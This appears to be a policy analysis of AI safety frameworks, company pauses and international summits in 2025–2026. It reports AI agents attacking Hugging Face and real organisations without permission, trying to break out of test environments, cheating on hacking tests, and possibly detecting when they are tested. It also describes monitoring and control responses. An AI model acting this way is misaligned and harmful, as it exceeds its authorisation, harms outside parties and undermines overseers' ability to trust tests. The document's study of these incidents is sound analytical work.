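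Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that were made public only that summer. All were in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials, experts tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that could run commands on a computer when its browser opened a particular file, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. The threshold refers to "many" systems and these are only a few, so OpenAI may have had further evidence or preferred to be cautious.

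For models at this level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that much work remained paused, but that some of Astra's training and testing was continuing under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced both that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

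Outsiders therefore never saw a time when Astra was officially Critical and all its development was halted. OpenAI may have followed its rule, which allows development to continue once the safeguards exist, but the company itself chose when to designate the model Critical and judged the safeguards. In 2025 it had expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical, but in mid-August 2026 it still described a revision as future work.

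Because of the designation, OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and warned customers that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work. It also had to guard against two dangers, a malicious user and a model that attacks without permission. OpenAI addressed the first by training Astra to refuse attempts to get round its restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of these attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added filters and monitoring to catch what the model does not refuse.

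To test for the second danger, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the attack on Hugging Face, and gave the models an opportunity to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the July incident, but it is weaker evidence about situations that OpenAI did not think to test. Anthropic also warns that models may become better at detecting when they are being tested.

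### Anthropic gives up its pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It warns that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

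If one developer pauses alone, whether the world becomes more dangerous depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's models add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and a less careful rival's add five, for a total of seven. If Anthropic pauses, its two points disappear, but the rival may gain customers and researchers. The pause lowers the total if the rival's contribution rises to six points, and raises it if the contribution rises to eight. Anthropic's policy assumes something like the second case but doesn't estimate how much more dangerous a rival would become.

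Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it released the new version. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial might have helped, but such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the American government had turned towards competitiveness instead. Some safeguards were also beyond any single company. RAND had judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

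The new policy replaces the general pledge with three conditional ones.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay if necessary |
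| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

The first two promises apply only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. They also don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. If American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei has said, the first promise might produce only a short delay. In April Anthropic added a clarification, which version 3.4 retains, that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, though this does not oblige it to pause.

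### What the critics say

Williams and Freund set out the objections and share some of them. The old pledge made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and a real pause would have been a costly and therefore credible signal that the danger was serious. It might have moved governments to solve the problem that Anthropic says it cannot solve alone. A published report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but defended the release would attract much less attention. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken them too. If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should also be campaigning harder for regulation.

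Some critics also felt misled because they had thought the pledge was unconditional, though a footnote had always contained an exception. In the first version, the exception covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted Anthropic would ever pause, so they think it lost less by abandoning the pledge than others believe. They came to prefer an honest statement of Anthropic's limits to a promise it would not keep.

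The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate the work of an entry-level researcher, though it acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If the model had reached that level, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the danger of misaligned goals. Two weeks later the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it had not used the finding to avoid the subject, although the timing looks convenient.

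In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. These reports cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks, and explain why it decided to proceed. It also sets public, non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund value the added openness but point out that Anthropic mostly evaluates its own work. Anthropic must seek outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information or, since April, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one.

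The other two developers also make allowances for careless rivals. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protection. It must confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more careful than the rival. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a model that could be misused is acceptable, because releasing one more may add little danger. Each rule is reasonable for a company that has no influence over the others. But if every developer follows such a rule, a single careless release could lower the standard for all, and none would be obliged to raise it again.

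### The pauses of summer 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did more to stop training that summer than the thresholds had. OpenAI's framework had warned in 2025 that a model that could hack well and act alone might get around the isolation and monitoring on which all the company's other safeguards depended. But at the time of the attack, OpenAI was not monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools.

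After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

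Neither company waited for its competitors to be equally careful before pausing. This counts against the strongest version of Anthropic's argument, since a company can evidently stop for a few weeks without falling behind. But the pauses were short and close together, so they don't show what would happen to a developer that stopped alone for six months.

Employees called for restraint in a letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", before the companies announced their pauses. In his essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination among developers on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry did not need a general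 slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

Altman's pledge is an example of what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", in which one developer's precautions encourage others to adopt them. Admitting evaluators was also the easiest proposal to match, because two companies can do it without anyone else and it does not itself slow them down, though evaluators may find a danger that leads to a delay. Coordinating on speed requires nearly every developer to take part. If Meta continued at full speed while the others slowed, Anthropic's reasoning from February would apply to Meta just as it does to a Chinese company.

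Beijing objected to the essay, in which Amodei also called for democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible. From Anthropic's position, the two aims can support each other, because a longer lead gives a careful developer more time to stop. But an agreement to slow down would eventually need China's consent, and China has little reason to give it if the same plan requires it to stay behind. Amodei could answer that a lead is insurance in case no agreement is possible. However, the more a government does to protect that lead, for instance by tightening chip controls, the harder it may be to reach an agreement.

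### Copied models

American developers complain that Chinese companies copy their models by distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. The copying company avoids much of the research cost. This is a commercial loss for the developer, which paid for the research and then has to compete with a cheaper product.

Distillation can also be a safety problem. A copy may reproduce a dangerous ability without the original's filters, monitoring or restrictions on who may use it. Distillation also shortens the leader's advantage, and under Anthropic's policy a shorter lead reduces the time the company has promised to wait. The complaint therefore concerns both money and safety, and a company need not separate them when it asks a government for help.

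A government can separate trade concerns about copied models from security concerns by asking what the copied model can do. Anthropic drew this distinction in October 2024, when it removed protection against distillation from the security standard for its less capable models. According to the policy's changelog, distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but the models under this standard had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. On that reasoning, trade negotiators can handle the copying of a model that writes good advertisements, but security officials should also be involved if the model can help make a biological weapon, whichever country the copier is in.

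### How far commercial interest decides

Several features of the frameworks suit the companies that wrote them. The allowances for careless rivals let a developer continue when stopping would be expensive. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security for a model if it judges that the benefits of releasing it openly outweigh the risks, and it aims to balance safety with innovation. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the April version an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. Naming a danger can also be good publicity, because announcing that a model can break into well-protected systems may attract buyers who defend such systems.

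Developers' commercial interests may also help explain why no company tracks certain dangers. If the main concern were that one developer might become too powerful, the remedy would be to limit that developer, whereas the remedy for misuse is a better-guarded product, which the developer can sell.

There is also good evidence against a purely commercial explanation. OpenAI's pauses delayed its best product, and its monitoring uses computing power it could have sold. Anthropic applied stricter protection against biological misuse in May 2025, although it was unsure whether its models had reached the level that required it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both sell AI to the public and would benefit from ignoring manipulation, but OpenAI removed it from its framework while Google DeepMind added it. OpenAI and Anthropic also made opposite choices about cyberattacks. Williams and Freund suggest that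 Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and profit does not obviously explain that disagreement about risk.

Commercial interest seems to affect which remedies developers propose more than which dangers they name. Companies have named grave threats from their own products, including weapons, uncontrolled research and sabotage by the models, but have been much less willing to promise to stop if competitors do not. A government could therefore take a developer's warning about a new danger fairly seriously, especially when the warning costs the company sales, but still want someone else to decide which safeguards are enough. It should be more sceptical when the proposed remedy mainly restrains a competitor, as with chip controls and action against distillation, and ask for evidence it can check without the company's help.

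## Summits, safety institutes and smaller allies

Governments have also tried to agree on which AI dangers matter most. They have held four summits, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each ended with a non-binding declaration. Over the same period, several governments set up institutes to test AI models. An institute's choice of tests is better evidence of its government's priorities than a declaration, because testing takes money and staff.

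### Four declarations

Britain called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union (EU) agreed on a text there. That text, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), concentrates on the most capable models and names two sources of danger, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control". The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also wanted to address everyday problems such as bias and privacy. They did not mention the danger from rival states, and they accepted that each country might regulate AI differently.

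A smaller group met on the second day, without China: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States, the EU and ten AI companies. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the group recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on tests.

Six months later, the leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed a declaration in Seoul. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and promised to protect democratic values, but did not describe how AI might cause a catastrophe. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a much more specific statement. They agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it helped "non-state actors" obtain chemical or biological weapons. They were also worried about models that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving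 people or copying themselves without permission. They hoped to propose thresholds for such capabilities before the next summit. China did not sign either text. Both appear in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and invited a much wider range of countries. The Paris statement, published with a list of its signatories by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), deals with unequal access to AI, market concentration, jobs, energy use and the reliability of information. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety but set no thresholds and did not mention weapons or loss of control. China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

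India's AI Impact Summit went further in the same direction. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. Its security passage recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and names no catastrophic danger. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the declaration.

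| Summit | Signatories | Bletchley countries that signed | Grave dangers in the text | Other concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 28 countries and the EU | 28 | Misuse, loss of control | Disinformation, bias, privacy |
| Seoul (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | 25 | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | Unequal access, energy use |
| Paris | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 22 | None | Market concentration, jobs, energy use, unequal access |
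| New Delhi | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 26 | None | Access, skills, energy use |

The New Delhi figures come from the embassy's list, but Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a slightly higher total of 91 endorsers.

These texts mentioned concentration of power only briefly. The Paris signatories wanted to avoid "market concentration". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that before the New Delhi summit, many people hoped middle powers could stop a few American and Chinese companies from taking most of the benefits of AI. The declaration instead called for affordable access to AI resources. The largest companies could help meet that aim by selling more of their products, but other countries would then remain just as dependent on them.

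The companies' promises changed in a similar way. In Seoul, 16 of them committed to identifying, assessing and managing the risks of their models. In New Delhi, the voluntary commitments were about evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

New evidence cannot easily explain why the gravest dangers disappeared from the declarations. Models became more capable between 2023 and 2026, and Anthropic reported the GTG-1002 espionage campaign three months before the New Delhi summit. If governments had simply responded to events, cyberattacks would have been more prominent in New Delhi than at Bletchley Park. All four summits took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the declarations don't show how governments would rank loss of control now.

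### Why Britain and the United States refused in Paris

The Paris summit statement contained little about AI safety, so JD Vance's dismissal of safety at the summit hardly explains why the United States refused to sign. Many observers thought it objected partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are missing from the list of signatories.

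The British government gave almost the opposite reason. It agreed with much of the statement but thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, struggled to identify what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

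Some suspected that Britain had followed the United States, its strongest ally. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street denied this. Britain's stated reason is less convincing because the two countries made the same choice about all four declarations, and because in New Delhi Britain endorsed a text that did no more for national security than the one it had rejected. But a government might refuse a weak text while it still hopes for a strong one, then sign a weaker text a year later because it no longer expects anything better.

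Of the ten countries in the smaller Bletchley group, only Britain and the United States did not sign in Paris. Japan and South Korea signed even though they rely on American forces for their defence. The fear of abandonment that Snyder describes could explain why Britain would stay close to Washington, but other allies that signed had the same fear. If Britain did follow the United States, it was probably because its government valued something specific, such as access to American AI companies, rather than because allies in general had no choice.

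RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests, as a third explanation, that Britain was defending the legacy of Bletchley Park against a statement that neglected it. Three days after the Paris summit ended, the government renamed the institute it had founded as part of that legacy.

### From safety to security in Britain

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. The UK Government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four areas for its first tests: capabilities that malicious people could use, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society include bias, threats to privacy and damage to democracy. The document also states that both safety and security are "in scope".

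On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

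Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change". In a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. Readers can compare both claims with the list of publications on AISI's website, which runs from February 2024 to October 2026.

| Subject | Remit in 2023 | Announcement in 2025 | Publications after the renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
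| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included | Yes, many |
| Loss of control | Included | Not mentioned | Yes, many |
| Persuasion and political information | Included | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Fraud | Not named | Included | Yes |
| Child sexual abuse material | Not named | Included | Yes |
| Bias | Included | Excluded | No post devoted to it |

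The announcement's largest omission was loss of control, one of the institute's main subjects. Less than a month after the renaming, AISI outlined its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. That spring it published a test of whether AI systems can copy themselves. It later studied whether models would sabotage safety research and whether agents can escape the closed environments used to test them. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants of an alignment programme, for which it and its partners had raised £27 million.

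Kyle was therefore mostly right about the work, with two exceptions. Fraud and child abuse became much more prominent, and bias left the remit. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* feared that this would leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed. The practical loss may have been small, since the titles of AISI's earlier posts do not mention bias. In its first year, AISI tested 16 models for several dangers, including effects on society, according to its *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. But the old remit would have allowed it to do more on bias later.

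AISI's list of publications is imperfect evidence of its priorities, because AISI withholds sensitive results and the number of posts on a subject does not show how many people work on it. The list is still more informative than the institute's name, which changed in a day while most of the research continued.

AISI's work has also made security and loss of control harder to separate. In July 2026 it reported that it had found models cheating in all its tests of hacking skill. Within about two months, it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had carried out an unsanctioned attack through the software supply chain. The institute had set out to measure what criminals could do with a model, and then had to explain what a model had done against its staff's wishes. A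 government that funded work only on security or only on loss of control would have been badly prepared for this incident.

### The network changes its name

In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU also said they wanted to build an international network of institutes to advance "the science of AI safety". They suggested that members could share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents and design tests together. Ten institutes held the first meeting in November 2024. By February 2026 the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the British and American institutes had done.

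The new name describes a method but not its purpose. This helps a group whose members have different priorities. An institute focused on hackers and one focused on loss of control both need to know how much computing power to give a model during a test, because too little can make the model look less capable than it is. They can agree on an answer without ranking the two dangers.

The network's practical work seems to have changed less than its name. A joint exercise reported in July 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. AISI's posts on the network's 2026 meetings cover good practice in testing, which was part of the original plan. Its list doesn't mention a shared system for monitoring incidents, another idea from Seoul. Such a system might have helped Australia learn sooner that OpenAI's AI had entered its Medicare portal.

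### Russia, China or the American supplier

Allies can run tests together while they disagree about whom to fear. RUSI's *The Impact of Evolving Threat Perceptions on the Transatlantic Alliance* finds that China is the main concern of American security policy under both parties, while defence against Russia has become Europe's dominant aim since the invasion of Ukraine. European governments have become warier of China too, but they trade with it and fear entrapment, meaning being drawn into an American confrontation with it. They also fear a form of abandonment in which the United States makes a deal with Russia at their expense.

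The paper covers security in general and mentions AI only as one of the technologies that both American parties want to keep from China. Its findings still suggest that allies could see the same AI threat differently. An American official may see Chinese progress in AI as a direct military challenge in Asia, while a Polish or Finnish official may worry more about Russian hackers using AI models, wherever those were made. Both can support better cyber defences, but they may disagree about whether tighter restrictions on chips for China are worth the lost trade.

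Europe also worries about its dependence on American technology, a concern the United States can hardly share. RUSI expects Europeans to see America, as well as China, as an economic challenge if Washington uses that dependence against them. An American order like the suspension of Anthropic's model could disrupt European hospitals or ministries that relied on it. For Europeans, this danger resembles both the threat from rival states and the concentration of power, although the state is an ally and the companies are Europe's own suppliers.

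The EU puts different dangers first in different policies. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names four systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
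- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

None of the four risks involves dependence on foreign companies, which the EU tries to reduce through its industrial policy. The first three are close to what governments discussed at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Five months earlier, the EU had endorsed the Paris statement, which mentioned none of those three. Its experts were writing rules about catastrophic risks at the time, so the omission did not mean that the EU had lost interest in them.

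The EU also has a procedure that binds its members to a common position. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all the national delegations had voted to endorse the Paris statement by 6 February, four days before the summit began. A member that wanted to side with the United States in Paris would have had to reverse, in front of the others, a position it had just approved. All 27 signed. Britain had left the EU, so it had no such vote to reverse.

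This unity may not extend to harder questions. RUSI thinks Europe is unlikely to become a challenger to the United States in the foreseeable future, and that the European consensus on defence will probably break down as American forces withdraw. Countries near Russia, which depend most on American protection, would then move closer to Washington, while France and others would seek more independence. If that happens, European countries could divide over AI along the same lines, with some buying American systems to please an ally and others paying more for European ones. A declaration would not reveal that division, because both groups could sign it without giving anything up.

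### Canada between its ally and its own list

Unlike Britain, Canada signed in Paris even though the United States did not. Six weeks later, the Privy Council Office co-hosted the Ottawa exercise on the future of AI. The report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota lists dangers from misuse to loss of control but does not single out China as an enemy. It recommends checks to prevent any company, political leader or country from using AI to dominate others. Because Canada borders the leading AI power, that advice could apply to an ally as well as a rival. An American government that wants "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance would find it difficult to accept. This may be a reason for a smaller ally to describe the danger without naming who might cause it.

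Cass-Beggs and da Mota think the worst dangers will probably require cooperation among all the governments with authority over leading AI companies, above all the United States and China. They advise that if those two are unwilling, other governments should build the foundations of agreements that the leading powers could join later. For example, Canada, Britain and the EU could agree on how to test whether a model can be controlled, and on who must approve it. An agreement without the United States would not cover what most frontier developers do at home, but it could affect which of those developers' products member countries let their citizens use.

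This plan would also test how far a smaller ally would go. Preparing a text takes little effort, but a country that refused a powerful American model would lose the benefits of using it and might anger Washington. Neither the exercise nor its report committed Canada to accepting those consequences, and the report does not necessarily represent the views of every participant.

### Does a wider coalition choose a safer enemy?

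A simple explanation for the changing declarations is that wide groups favour concerns that every member can sign, while a narrow alliance can name an enemy. Suppose each member has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of objecting to a sentence about a particular danger, and a single objection removes it. If the objections are independent, the sentence survives in a group of *n* members with probability 0.95^*n*. That would be about 57% for the 11 members of the leaders' group in Seoul, 23% for the 29 in the full Bletchley group and 1% for the 89 New Delhi endorsers.

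In practice, members' objections are not independent of one another, because they depend on which threat a text names. China would certainly object to being called a threat, however large the group, while no delegation represents terrorists or an AI system that has escaped control. A wide coalition can therefore name an enemy if no member has to defend it. The Seoul ministers did this when they wrote about "non-state actors" and biological weapons. Mentioning state weapons programmes would have been much harder.

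The explanation fits New Delhi best. That summit had the most members and the least specific text, and even countries at war with each other endorsed it. The explanation also fits NATO, whose members singled out China in 2024 as a systemic challenge to their "interests, security and values". Britain and the United States could likewise examine a rival's product together without needing anyone else's agreement. In July 2026 their institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it weaker at hacking than the leading closed American models.

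At Seoul, the narrow group of leaders named neither China nor any specific danger, while the larger group of ministers produced the most precise text of all four summits, so narrower groups are not always more specific. A narrow alliance can name an enemy but may choose not to, and the EU in particular avoids singling out countries in its economic policy. The type of meeting may have mattered more than its size, since leaders often agree on general aims and leave the details to ministers.

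The Paris summit does not fit well either. Two of the most important participants refused to sign its text, even though jobs, energy and inclusion look like concerns everyone could support. The American administration had changed three weeks earlier, and a subject that is harmless under one government can become controversial under the next. A year later the same administration endorsed the New Delhi text, which put more weight on voluntary measures by industry.

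Twenty-two of the 28 Bletchley countries, including China, India, Japan and Germany, also signed in Paris. The text they signed in 2023 warned of catastrophe, and the 2025 text did not. Membership also can't explain this change. The host is a better explanation, because it chooses the subject, writes the first draft and decides whom to invite. Britain wanted a summit on safety, France wanted one on action and the public interest, and India wanted one on development.

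A Tsinghua University scholar argues more broadly in Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025) that countries compete to define AI risk in ways that suit them. In this account, the United States stresses existential danger from frontier models, which makes its companies essential partners in controlling them. Europe stresses ethics, where it has experience as a regulator, and China calls safety a global public good in order to challenge Western dominance. The description of Europe and China is plausible, but by the time the article appeared in September 2025, the American government had been playing down existential danger for months. The theory would need to account for changes of government as well as national interest.

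Size, host and American policy all changed between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, so four summits are too few to separate their effects. A fifth summit would be a more useful comparison if a government that cared about loss of control hosted it and invited all the New Delhi countries. If they agreed to name that danger, the host would matter more than the summit's size. If the warning was removed during negotiations, leaked drafts or delegates' accounts might show who removed it, and smaller allies that wanted it would have a reason to continue in a narrower group.
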